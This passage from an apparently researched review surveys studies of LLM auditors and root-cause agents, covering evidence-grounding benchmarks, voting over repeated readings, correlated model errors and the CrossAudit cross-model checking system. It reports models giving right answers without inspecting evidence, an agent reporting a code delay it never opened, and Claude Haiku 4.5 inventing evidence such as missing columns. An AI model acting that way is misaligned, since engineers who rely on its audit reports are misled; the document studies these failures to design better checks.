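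In the main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when the right figure is $127 million. No test fails and no error appears. The fault is in the exchange-rate table, where a date shifted by one day makes the pipeline use the previous day's rates. The error passes through the payments table, which converts amounts to dollars, and then through the revenue table to the dashboard. Those three tables form the accepted path. A harmless view of the payments data and a ticket attributing the error to the dashboard's query are false leads.

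Two solvers name the exchange-rate table. One inspects the rates and the payments, traces the dependencies, and gets an evidence recall of 1. The other reads the dashboard figure and a build log, then guesses, and gets an evidence recall of 1/3. Neither the figure nor the log is one of the three tables, so the tools presumably recorded one of the tables as well. A benchmark that scored only the answer would rate them equally.

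### How often right answers lacked evidence

The comparison of models used 13 of the 83 environments and nine kinds of fault. Each model attempted 64 tasks twice. The seven models the paper classes as proprietary were right 48% of the time on average, and on average 18% of a model's right answers were unsupported. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate at 69%, with 15% of its right answers unsupported. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the least accurate at 20%, with almost the same share unsupported, 16%. More accurate models therefore didn't reliably give better-supported answers.

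All 75 unsupported right answers came from cases with an explicit failure, such as an error message or a failing test, where they made up 23% of the right answers. In the silent cases, all 105 right answers had enough evidence. This is probably because an error message can contain the name of the offending column, which a model can simply repeat. When Kwok and colleagues withheld the logs but kept the description of the symptom precise, the results changed very little. When they also made the description vague, both accuracy and the number of unsupported right answers fell.

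The worst faults in machine-learning pipelines produce no error message. With no message to copy from, the models could only succeed by tracing the fault, which is mildly reassuring for pipeline audits. But people can accidentally supply a similar shortcut. If an engineer titles a ticket "possible leakage in the March retrain", the auditor may well report leakage without looking for it.

Accuracy also fell with distance from the symptom, approaching zero when the fault was five steps away, though few cases were that deep. A fault in raw data can easily be five steps from a served prediction. The models neglected some kinds of evidence as well. Each looked at query plans, which show how a database will carry out a query, in 12% of attempts or fewer. In one case GPT-5 blamed the wrong table and never opened an incident report that described the missing link between two tables.

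### Training a model to look

Kwok and colleagues also trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to investigate better. The model attempted each task several times, and its reward for a right answer depended on how much of the evidence path it had inspected. On about 500 held-out tasks, the share of right answers that were backed by enough evidence rose from 83.7% to 94.6%. Accuracy also rose, from 29.2% to 36.7%, so inspecting more evidence seems to have helped the model find the cause as well as support its answer.

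Training the model to imitate correct evidence paths had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell to 17.1%, and more than half of the correct answers were unsupported. A related kind of training produced only small gains on the main test, where Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.6% and its unsupported rate hardly changed.

The benchmark accepts only one evidence path per case, which can make a sound diagnosis look unsupported. Suppose an engineer compares the exchange-rate table with a central bank's published rates and sees that every rate is a day old. That would be excellent evidence, but the engineer would score 1/3 for inspecting only one of the three tables. Kwok and colleagues found that in 7 of the 64 tasks, a solver who followed a single shortest route could fall below the threshold. A model can also score well without understanding the evidence, because the measure records only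 which objects the model opened.

The faults in DataTrace occur in tables and queries, which also make up the early stages of a machine-learning pipeline, so it is more relevant here than most tests on cloud services. It doesn't include faults in splitting, training or evaluation, but a similar map could cover those stages. For patients who appear on both sides of a split, the path might run from the patient table through the splitting code to the two sets of rows.

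### The same gap in cloud services

OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark of microservice failures, also scores the answer and the route to it separately. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that agents correctly identified a faulty service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path only 61.5% of the time. If all verified paths belong to right answers, about 19% of the right answers lacked a verified path, close to the rate in DataTrace.

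*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replays 754 verified faults in two applications that run on Kubernetes. Each case has about three facts to establish, and the benchmark accepts, on average, about three ways to establish each one. For example, a service may receive no traffic because it looks for programs with a label that none of them carries. An agent can show this by reading the service's settings and the programs' labels separately, or by reading one configuration file that contains both.

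In Cloud-OpsBench, GPT-5 was right but had incomplete evidence in 33.1% of cases for one application and 29.4% for the other. It was right in 68% of cases for each, so between 40% and 50% of its right answers had incomplete evidence. That is much higher than the 18% in DataTrace, partly because Cloud-OpsBench requires all of the evidence and DataTrace requires only half.

Wang and colleagues checked 100 of these incomplete investigations, by GPT-5 and two other models, to see whether the benchmark had scored them unfairly. Only 5 had been scored unfairly, because the agent had found a valid route that the benchmark didn't list. In 73 the agent had stopped at a revealing log message without tracing its source, and in 22 it had guessed from ambiguous evidence. One agent saw that a service's response time had risen from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds and reported an artificial delay in its code.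 The code did contain a three-second pause, but the agent had reported it without opening the code. An auditor would make the same mistake if it reported leakage because a test score was suspiciously high, without opening the code that splits the data.

Collecting all the evidence doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, had complete evidence and still gave a wrong diagnosis in about a fifth of cases.

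### Letting code extract the evidence

One way to tie a diagnosis to the run is to let ordinary code find the evidence and give the model only the results. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system of this kind for diagnosing microservices.

The code computes what is normal for each measurement over the whole day, then looks for unusual values in the half hour around the failure, with different tests for different kinds of measurement. For instance, a series that is almost always zero must rise by a minimum amount, because otherwise a tiny change would look enormous. Other code looks for slow or failed calls and for bursts of log messages. Each finding becomes an "evidence card" with the component, the type of resource, the starting time and some possible reasons. If several programs on the same machine slow down together, the code adds a card for the machine.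 The language model reads the cards and can request more detail through a few read-only tools, but it can't run code or search the raw files.

In one case, the cards pointed to two databases, two containers and two machines. The databases had brief spikes just after 04:00, but the system as a whole did not deteriorate until 04:19, so the model ruled them out. One container's processor use had been high since 04:19, while another container on the same machine was normal. A fault in the machine would have affected both, so the model correctly blamed the container.

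EviRCA answered between 40.6% and 43.9% of 335 cases fully correctly, depending on the language model. With the same language models, an agent that writes and runs its own code on the raw data got at most 13.4% and used 15 to 26 times as much text. Another method, which received measurements that engineers had selected as informative, got only 15.2%. The model evidently needed to know what was abnormal as well as where to look.

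The weakness of this design is that the model can't recover anything the code misses. In 22.5% of the failures with a single fault, none of the cards included the faulty component. In one of the three systems, this happened in almost 90% of the failed network cases. In most of the other failures, the evidence was there but the model misjudged it, often by choosing a component that the fault had affected and that showed a stronger anomaly than the faulty component.

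DeepFix, which leaves the extraction to Deepchecks, has the same weakness. In the food-waste case, the checks did not show the language model what the labels were.

### A fixed order of stages

Code can also set the order in which the model works and record what it reads. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) presents ARGUS, which does this for economics papers and is unrelated to the Kubernetes tool of the same name described earlier. ARGUS examines studies that estimate a policy's effect by comparing changes in an affected group with changes in an unaffected one. These studies assume, for example, that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

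For each of 11 such requirements, ARGUS searches the paper for passages with matching words. A language model labels each passage as highly relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant. If any passage remains, a second model call judges whether the reported evidence is adequate; otherwise the result is "unknown". ARGUS logs every step and every cited passage, so a reader can see the basis for each judgement.

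Zhang and colleagues planted 11 flaws, one at a time, in a short invented study and compared ARGUS with simpler versions of it. Every version in this table that uses a language model uses GPT-4o.

| Version | Flaws found, of 11 | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search without a language model | 2 | 0 |
| One question about the whole study | 9 | 1 |
| One question per requirement, with the whole study | 11 | 11 |
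| ARGUS, with search and relevance check | 8 | 22 |

No version raised a false alarm about the clean study. The search and relevance check made ARGUS miss three flaws that the model found when it could read everything. In all three cases, the researchers had deleted a section, so the search found nothing and ARGUS answered "unknown". In a larger test with 33 flaws, the version without a search found 29 and ARGUS found 24 or 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

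On 26 real papers, ARGUS answered "unknown" about 40% of the time. Two people labelled five of the papers by hand, and both found relevant evidence for 19 of the 22 requirements on which ARGUS had abstained. ARGUS rated the risk too high on 25 of the other 33 requirements and too low on none. In most of those cases, the search had returned only loosely related passages, and the model inferred from these that the paper lacked the evidence.

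A rule that lowered high ratings based on weak search results raised matches with the human labels from 8 to 25 of 33. But always answering "medium" would have matched 26, and the researchers derived the rule from the same five papers.

These were papers, but an auditor that searches a pipeline's code has the same problem. If it finds no step that removes duplicate rows, the step may be missing or may have an unexpected name. The log would show which files the auditor had read, but an engineer would still have to check the others.

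### Requiring every citation to exist

A simpler constraint is to give each piece of evidence an identifier and reject any diagnosis that cites a nonexistent identifier. In July 2026, Park, Zhao and colleagues tested this in biology in *Auditing Retrieval-Augmented LLM Hypotheses for Longitudinal Cell Painting Morphology*. In Cell Painting, researchers stain cells with fluorescent dyes and measure their size, shape and texture from photographs. The team exposed human cells to five dose rates of radiation for nine weeks and asked a Gemini model to explain how the cells had changed.

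Each prompt contained measurements, similar results from a public database and extracts from papers, all with identifiers. Every hypothesis had to cite at least one measurement and one retrieved item from the prompt. A program checked this, and the model could retry up to three times if its answer broke the rules. None of the model's 136 hypotheses contained an invalid reference.

This result was partly guaranteed because the program rejected answers with invalid references. Park and colleagues don't report how many answers failed at first, so the result doesn't show how often the model would invent references without this check. The check is still worth having because it is easy to apply.

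Park and colleagues acknowledge that an identifier can exist without supporting the claim, so they also compared each proposed explanation with the features that had changed most. On average, they associated only 43% of those features with the explanation. At the lowest dose rate, even the best-matching explanation reached only 24%, although every citation was valid.

That test also has a flaw, because its formula checks which features changed but not whether they rose or fell. In one example, the model proposed that the cells were in a state like senescence, in which cells stop dividing and grow larger. Park and colleagues expect senescence to increase a texture measure called contrast. Contrast had decreased slightly, but their published score can be reproduced only by counting that decrease as a match.

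### Open-ended agents did better in another test

Each of these systems limits what the model can see, do or write. In August 2026, Lu and colleagues published results that suggest such limits can also do harm. They compared nine agent designs, all running on the same language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, on 500 faults in a train-booking application made of microservices.

| Agent | How it investigates | Right service named | Text used per case (thousands of tokens) |
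|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Chooses each query freely | 79.6% | 1,512 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Chooses each query freely | 79.2% | 1,744 |
| AIQ | Chooses each query freely | 77.6% | 1,516 |
| TaskWeaver | Follows a fixed plan | 65.2% | 672 |
| RCLAgent V2 | Checks each part of a recorded request separately | 53.4% | 773 |
| GoS | Tests only its most credible early hypothesis | 48.2% | 92 |
| OpenRCA agent | Answers as soon as it can | 46.6% | 364 |
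| OpsAgent | Reads features that code extracted in advance | 45.8% | 83 |
| mABC | Does not return for more evidence | 42.6% | 163 |

The top three, all general-purpose agents for research or coding, beat all five designs made for root-cause analysis. They also used far more text, so it's unclear whether they did better because they had more freedom or because they put in more effort.

This seems to contradict the EviRCA results because the two studies classify the OpenRCA agent differently. The EviRCA paper uses it as the example of unconstrained exploration because it writes and runs its own code on raw data. Lu and colleagues classify it as constrained because it stops early, after about six rounds of queries on average, compared with 45 to 54 for the top three. It did badly in both studies, but its scores of 13% and 46.6% aren't comparable, because the EviRCA test could also require the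 time and the reason of a fault, while Lu and colleagues only asked for the service.

The results also don't show that extracting evidence in advance always helps, since OpsAgent does this and came second to last here. Neither study compared EviRCA with an agent like Claude Code, so it is unclear which would perform better on the same faults.

In the Cloud-OpsBench study, Wang and colleagues ran the same language model, GLM-5.1, in five agent designs with the same diagnostic tools and the same limit on tool calls. In the larger application, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls was right in 55% of cases and had complete evidence in 38%. Codex, a general coding agent, was right in 67% and had complete evidence in 81%. Codex used about 60% more text than the simple loop, but OpenCode, another coding agent, used even more and did worse than Codex on both measures.

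### Using the evidence already found

Lu and colleagues mapped the route by which each fault had spread, then examined in detail how four of the agents had moved along it. In successful runs, the agents kept querying services on that route and followed up on earlier results, while in failed runs they more often queried unrelated services or made queries that returned nothing.

The choice of language model also mattered. ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy rose from 79.2% with Qwen to 90.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet acted on the evidence from the previous query in 54% of its rounds, compared with 25% for Qwen. More searching didn't compensate, since failed runs took more rounds than successful ones within most of the designs that query repeatedly.

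Even when agents named the right service, they often explained incorrectly some of how the fault had spread from one service to another. These explanations scored at most 0.67 on F1. An engineer who trusted the whole explanation because the service was right could have looked for damage in the wrong places.

Lu and colleagues sorted the failed runs into three groups: the agent never collected the deciding evidence, misread it, or overrode it with unsupported reasoning. They used these failures to design DiagGuard, a set of prompts and tools that can be added to an existing agent. Before the first query, DiagGuard shows the agent what the data contains and lists checks that agents often skip. It then makes the agent reconcile its answer with the collected evidence before committing to it.

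DiagGuard raised accuracy in all 14 combinations of agent, language model and dataset tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Both extremes come from a set of only 57 cases, so the smallest gain amounts to two more right answers. The largest gain was for an agent that had started at 3.5% accuracy. Across five runs on 400 other incidents, DiagGuard raised the accuracy of the ThinkDepth.ai agent from 43.5% to 52.5%. Showing the agent what the data contains and making it check its work each contributed about half of that gain.

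DiagGuard reduced the number of skipped checks, but in the set of 57 cases agents misinterpreted their evidence about as often as before. Getting an auditor to look at a validation curve should be easier than getting it to interpret the curve correctly.

### Which constraints help and which hide evidence

A sensible-sounding instruction can lower a model's accuracy even when the evidence stays the same. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, extracted the anomalies for each microservice failure once and gave them to GPT-5.2 under different instructions. The model solved 11 of 78 cases with a fixed five-step procedure and 22 without it.

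Most of the harm seems to have come from one criterion, which favoured the earliest anomaly as the cause. Removing only that criterion raised the number solved to 19. Gopal and Krishnan suspect that the earliest anomalies in a recording were often left over from a previous fault. These differences could still be due to chance, given the number of comparisons they made.

Rules for telling particular faults apart had a clearer effect. Gopal and Krishnan had a language model extract these rules from analyses of failed diagnoses on another installation of the same system, using the known causes. With the rules and the five steps, GPT-5.2 solved 28 cases instead of 11, a difference too large to attribute to chance. With the rules alone, it solved 33. A company could extract similar rules from its own confirmed incidents, but they may not help with a different system.

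The most helpful constraints either identified abnormalities before the model began, as EviRCA does, or made the model look further and check its answer, as DiagGuard does. The harmful ones withheld evidence from the model or steered it away from the relevant evidence. ARGUS discarded passages that its search failed to match, EviRCA's cards omitted most of the network faults in one system, and the five-step procedure favoured the wrong anomaly. A reasonable design for a machine-learning auditor would therefore run deterministic checks first and let the model query the data behind them. It would also require citations and report "I did not find this" separately from "this is missing".

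Access to the data may matter even more in machine-learning pipelines than in these experiments. A microservice system usually records many measurements automatically, so the evidence often already exists. A machine-learning pipeline may have no record of whether two tables share patients or what a label column contains, so the auditor has to run a query to find out.

If DeepFix's reasoning agent could query the dataset instead of only reading summaries, a useful rule would require it to support its top hypothesis with an observation that the strongest rival explanation does not predict.

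## Combining repeated readings with checks run by code

A language model's output varies from one run to the next, so a team can run an auditor several times on the same pipeline and compare the answers. This requires only computing time. How much it helps depends on how the team combines the answers and on whether the mistakes differ between runs.

### Majority votes and union rules

The best-known method is self-consistency, which dates from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). It has three steps:

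1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for its reasoning to vary.
2. Keep only the final answer from each reading.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing, and return the answer with the largest group.

This method raised the arithmetic scores of all four models tested in the original experiments, which used 40 readings per question. Numerical answers are easy to group, but grouping root causes would require a standard list like the one built from Amazon's support tickets.

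Voting makes the more likely answer win more often, whether or not it is right. Suppose five independent readings answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If each of five independent readings has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. When that chance is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting makes a poor auditor worse. Voting changes nothing if all five readings make the same errors.

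When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote with less than half the readings, as long as it is the most common. The earlier auditor gave three causes probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. If it names the causes in those proportions across repeated readings, the first cause will almost always win once there are enough readings. The output then looks very stable, but the evidence for that cause is no stronger.

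*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting hurts, using two small models and 198 graduate-level science questions. A vote over 64 readings was less likely to be right than a single reading on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger than these losses.

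An auditor that searches for faults can instead use a union rule, which flags an item if any reading flags it. This catches faults that most readings miss, but it also accumulates false alarms. If eight independent readings each have a false-positive rate of 2% and find 30% of the real faults, together they flag 1 − 0.98⁸, or 15%, of sound items and find 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, of the real faults.

| Rule | Real faults flagged | Sound items flagged |
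|---|---|---|
| One reading | 30% | 2% |
| Any of eight readings | 94% | 15% |
| At least five of eight readings | 6% | Almost none |

A majority rule would discard nearly everything this auditor finds. The union rule is better for a search, as long as something else then checks the flags.

### Errors that every reading repeats

These calculations assume independent readings, but readings by one model often share errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted such errors on trivia and science questions in models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors may therefore make up a larger share of the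 remaining errors as models improve.

Tan and colleagues also tested a common error-detection method that measures how much the samples differ in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores on self-consistent errors follow almost by definition, since those errors have no variation to measure.

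Repeated answers can also agree closely and still often be wrong. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers, 50 per question in each run. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the runs, and in 48% of those runs the answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini answered less consistently but was about as accurate. Agreement and correctness were positively but weakly correlated in every test. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the 48% is weak evidence about current models, but a team would need to measure the error rate among its own auditor's high-agreement answers before treating agreement as a reason for confidence.

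### Different models, similar mistakes

Using several models helps less when they make the same mistakes, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. Accurate models shared more errors than weak ones, even when different companies had made them. In one comparison by Tan and colleagues, a second model consistently repeated only 9.6% of the first model's self-consistent errors, but the second model was much larger and probably answered many of those questions correctly.

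How often two auditors are wrong together depends on their error rates and on how closely their errors go together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two models accept false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, two independent models would both be wrong 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between models' written answers, the figure is 2.1%.

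Choosing models from different families did little to reduce joint errors. In one set of tests, where each model's verdict was read from its internal activity instead of its text, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another set, the correlation also fell, but joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint errors also depend on each model's own error rate, so a more accurate second model may help more than a less similar one.

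Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a measured φ of 0.391, this is 2.2 votes, and no number of additional similar models could raise it above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of that quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

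A vote also can't return an answer that no model gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. That was about 2.5 times as many joint failures as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), separately written versions of a program in a 1986 experiment also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

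All of these tests used short-answer questions, not pipeline diagnoses. Shared errors seem at least as likely in diagnosis, because repeated readings of a pipeline usually start from the same incomplete artifacts. For example, no number of readings could have settled the food-waste case.

### What agreement can show about truth

If a pipeline has one fault and two readings name different causes, at least one reading is wrong, so disagreement is a good reason to investigate. Agreement shows that the answer is stable for the given model, instructions and evidence. It also makes the answer somewhat more likely to be right, but how much more likely has to be measured against known faults.

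New evidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than further argument does. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a model's eight answers to each medical question all agreed for more than half of the questions in three test sets, and 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. When the model was given retrieved evidence against its answer, it changed 14% to 27% of the wrong unanimous answers but only 3% to 6% of the right ones. An instruction to play devil's advocate, without new evidence, changed none of 746 answers. The model kept most of its wrong answers after receiving the counter-evidence, so this check is more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for correcting them.

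Gorbett and colleagues describe another inexpensive test, which is to present a claim and its opposite separately. An auditor that accepts both "the two tables share patients" and "the two tables share no patients" must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which. For models' written answers, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. In the rest, the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers were consistent and the test did not reveal the error.

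### Eight readings of the same code

In November 2026, Dong tested the union rule on the auditor in CrossAudit, a system in which one company's model checks the work of another's. The test was part of the same studies as the results on faulty tables described earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions from written specifications. Dong kept 110 functions that passed the tests shown to the model but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. GPT-5.6 Terra then read each function eight times without seeing the hidden tests. Dong counted a function as flagged if, in any reading, GPT-5.6 Terra reported a problem serious enough to block it.

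One reading found 10.7% of the faulty functions, and eight readings together found 30.0%. The share of correct functions flagged also rose, from about 4.5% to 16.0%. Both increases were limited because the readings tended to make the same judgements. If the readings had been independent and all the functions equally hard to judge, eight readings would have found about 60% of the faulty functions and flagged about 31% of the correct ones.

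Extra readings made each flag slightly less informative. A flag from a single reading multiplied the odds of a fault by about 2.4, and a flag from at least one of eight readings multiplied them by about 1.9. Recall was still rising at the eighth reading, which added almost two percentage points. Pooling 20 readings from three models flagged 48.2% of the faulty functions, but also 36.0% of the correct ones.

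Some faults may be impossible for any reader to find. The 20 pooled readings missed 57 of the faulty functions. Two models judged that for 44 of those, the specification didn't determine the behavior the hidden tests required. A machine-learning pipeline has the same problem if nobody wrote down whether to drop missing values or fill them in.

The results also depended on which problems counted as a flag. When only blocking problems counted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 4 of the 110 faulty functions and 5 of the 150 correct ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two groups. Sonnet reported many more problems than it rated as blocking, and when any reported problem counted, the same readings flagged 59.1% of the faulty functions and 34.0% of the correct ones. Sonnet also ran with its randomness turned down, so its readings hardly differed, and seven more of them added only three percentage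 points of recall.

Recall here is the share of faulty functions that the auditor objected to, whether or not it identified the fault. Dong kept the text of the findings for one reading by GPT-5.6 Terra, which objected to 9 of the 110 faulty functions. Two raters judged that it described the actual fault in five to seven of those nine.

### How the wording of the task changes the flags

Adding one sentence to the auditor's rulebook, an instruction to look for what the visible tests don't cover, changed the results more than adding models did. With this instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra found 60.9% of the faulty functions in eight readings and flagged 36.7% of the correct ones. In the 20 readings by three models, the models had flagged almost the same share of correct functions but found only 48.2% of the faulty ones.

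In a second study, a misleading task description caused many false alarms. The programs came from SciCode, a benchmark that divides scientific problems into steps and has tests written by scientists. Each program implemented one step, but the task description began with the whole problem, and the auditor sometimes objected that the program didn't solve all of it. Dong rewrote the description to identify the step as the required work, moved the whole problem to the end as context, and reran the auditor on the same programs.

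| Result over eight readings | Whole problem as the task | One step as the task |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs flagged | 87.7% | 72.8% |
| Correct programs flagged | 68.7% | 36.0% |

Recall fell by less than the false-positive rate did, and by one of Dong's tests the fall in recall could be due to chance. Some of the lost catches may not have identified the real fault. For example, an objection that a program solves only one step would count as a catch if the program was faulty, even though the objection has nothing to do with the fault.

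With the new wording, a single reading flagged 61.7% of the faulty programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. The other seven readings raised recall by 11 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 16. Improving the question was a better use of effort here than repeating it.

An ambiguous rule can have an even larger effect. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes an exploratory trial with 30 small synthetic experiment records, 10 of them clean. The rulebook required a unit and a source for "each numeric entry", but every record had some harmless entries without a source. GPT-5.1 applied the rule literally and blocked all 30 records. By a lenient count it found 41 of the 43 planted defects, but shuffling its findings at random among the records would have scored about 32. Auditors based on Claude applied the rule as intended, blocked none of the clean records and found 38 defects.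 Dong and Chen then rewrote the rule.

Asking for repairs can encourage false alarms too. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short programs met their requirements. They asked only for yes or no in one prompt, also for an explanation in a second, and for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no in a third. The models made more wrong judgements with the more detailed prompts, often rejecting correct code. An earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), calls the same tendency over-correction. It proposes a prompt that has the model list what the requirement demands and then check the code against each item, without asking for a fix.

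DeepFix produces faults, causes and fixes in a single run, so over-correction might contribute to findings such as the one that reported excellent performance as an issue. Nobody has tested whether it does, but a team could easily ask for repairs only after confirming the fault. Jin and Chen suggest using the repair as evidence, by running tests on both the original code and the model's corrected version.

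### The model names its evidence and code verifies it

CrossAudit divides the work between the model and deterministic checks. The checks run first, and no model can overrule a failed one. In its settings for scientific work, every number in a report must come with a file name and the exact passage that contains the number. The model chooses this evidence, since that requires understanding the report, and a program then looks up the passage and compares it with the number.

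This goes further than the rule in the cell-biology study, where a program confirmed only that each cited identifier existed. CrossAudit also marks a finding as verified if code produced it and can reproduce it, and as raised if it is only a model's reading. Depending on the project's settings, a serious finding without support from code either blocks the work or goes to a person.

Dong and Chen give two reasons for this division. Models from different companies may have learned the same mistakes from the same public text, while a script isn't trained on text. Models can also be unreliable at exact comparisons. While preparing a later study, Dong and Chen told an auditor model to convert units before claiming that two numbers were inconsistent. On five clean records, it quoted the right conversion factor and inputs but got the multiplication wrong. Its largest error was about 20 times the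 difference it was supposed to judge, and it declared two of the records contradictory. A four-line script made the comparison correctly every time.

The same division of work would suit a machine-learning pipeline. An auditor that reports possible leakage could name the two tables and the patient column, and a program could count the patients who appear in both. An auditor that attributes a problem to a bad training run could name the measurement that looks wrong, and a program could compare it with the same measurement from a reference run.

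### What each side caught

Dong's third study tested this division on reported results. It used 74 correct scientific programs, each packaged with its inputs, a run log, a results file and a short report. Each package had a clean copy and a faulty copy. In 49 of the faulty copies, the files were inconsistent, for example because two digits were swapped in the report. In the other 25, Dong had multiplied a result by 1,000 or changed it by 5% and written the wrong value into the log, the results file and the report.

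The fourth study used 280 data tables of 120 rows each, and half the tables had a planted fault. Each table came with a card describing its columns, and a program written from the cards checked for problems such as impossible values and duplicate rows. In both studies the model, again GPT-5.6 Terra, read each item four times, and one serious finding was enough for a flag.

| Items | Number | Flagged by code | Flagged by the model | Flagged by either |
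|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results that disagree between files | 49 | 49 | Not measured separately | 49 |
| Wrong results repeated in every file | 25 | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| Clean results | 74 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Faulty data tables | 140 | 92 | 65 | 112 |
| Clean data tables | 140 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The model's result on the first row isn't independent of the code's because the model's instructions included the code's findings. The code checks whether the files agree, so it could not detect errors repeated consistently across them. The model usually detected these errors by working out the answer from the program. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1000. Its finding about the fault was sound in 21 of the 23 cases, and in the other two it reached the right verdict through a wrong calculation.

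Data leakage resembles these repeated errors. If test rows reach the training data, the same inflated score can appear in the evaluation log, the results file and the report. A check that traces the score to its source would pass, but an auditor would still have to examine how the pipeline produced the score.

Running the program again was a stronger check than comparing the files. It caught 70 of the 74 wrong results. In the other four, the values were so close to zero that the change fell within the allowed rounding error. In machine learning, re-running an evaluation is often practical even when retraining the model isn't. Re-running would expose a wrongly copied score but not leakage, because a leaking pipeline produces the same inflated score again.

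On the data tables, the model was most useful when finding a fault required knowing what the columns meant. One row described a compound of three atoms whose radii differed by up to 135 picometres but gave their average radius as 1.6. The model identified these figures as inconsistent, and Dong had converted the second one to a different unit. The program missed 28 of the tables with mixed units or swapped columns, and the model correctly described the fault in 18 of those 28.

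The code and the language model together still missed 28 faulty tables, including all 20 with a shuffled target column. Shuffling breaks the link between the inputs and the target, but each value still looks normal, so the code had no rule to detect it. A check that fits a simple model and looks for rows with unusually large prediction errors might find this fault.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker auditor, flagged 67 of the 140 clean tables. For at least 48 of these, it invented evidence that the file contradicted, by misstating the number of rows, for example, or reporting a column as missing when it was there. A short deterministic program could have refuted all of those claims before an engineer saw them.

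### False alarms that were real defects

Dong read all 12 of the model's flags on clean results and found that eight were correct. According to the reports, each program had run on the inputs in a particular file, but in nine packages the inputs were written into the command that ran the program. The model flagged seven of the nine clean copies for this discrepancy. It also correctly identified two wrong unit labels, one in one of those seven packages. The other four flags rested on wrong calculations or on a syntax error that didn't exist.

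Counting all 12 flags as false positives gives a rate of 16%. Excluding the eight defective items gives 4 of 66, or 6%. The four flags on clean data tables were requests for fuller column descriptions, which may be reasonable but are unrelated to any planted fault.

Dong confirmed few of the auditor's apparent false alarms as real defects. Dong also had the auditor reread the 150 correct functions from the first study and ran the inputs named in its objections. The auditor flagged 20 functions, but only two gave a different result from the reference solution on such an input. Nine gave the same result, and the other nine objections contained no input that could be run. A team testing an auditor on its own "clean" pipelines should therefore read every flag before calculating a false-positive rate.

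### How far the CrossAudit results carry over

Dong, who directed these studies, also helped design CrossAudit. An AI agent based on Claude ran the studies, and no human rated any of the findings. The main recall figures come from hidden tests and planted faults, so they don't depend on a model's opinion, but models judged whether findings were sound and whether specifications were clear enough. GPT-6 Astra reviewed the reports and was also one of the auditors tested.

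A mistake in a follow-up experiment shows that consistent inputs can still be wrong. The auditor read the wrong program 384 times. Automatic checks correctly confirmed that every condition used the same program, but they did not detect that it was the wrong one. The agent noticed the mistake only while reading the material for another purpose.

The artifacts were also much smaller than those of a real pipeline. A model can read all of a 120-row table but not one with ten million rows, while a program that counts duplicates can process both. Dong planted the faults in the results and data studies, and natural faults may be harder to recognise. A company auditing its own pipeline would probably have to rely more on checks run by code than these studies did, with the model choosing the checks and interpreting their output.

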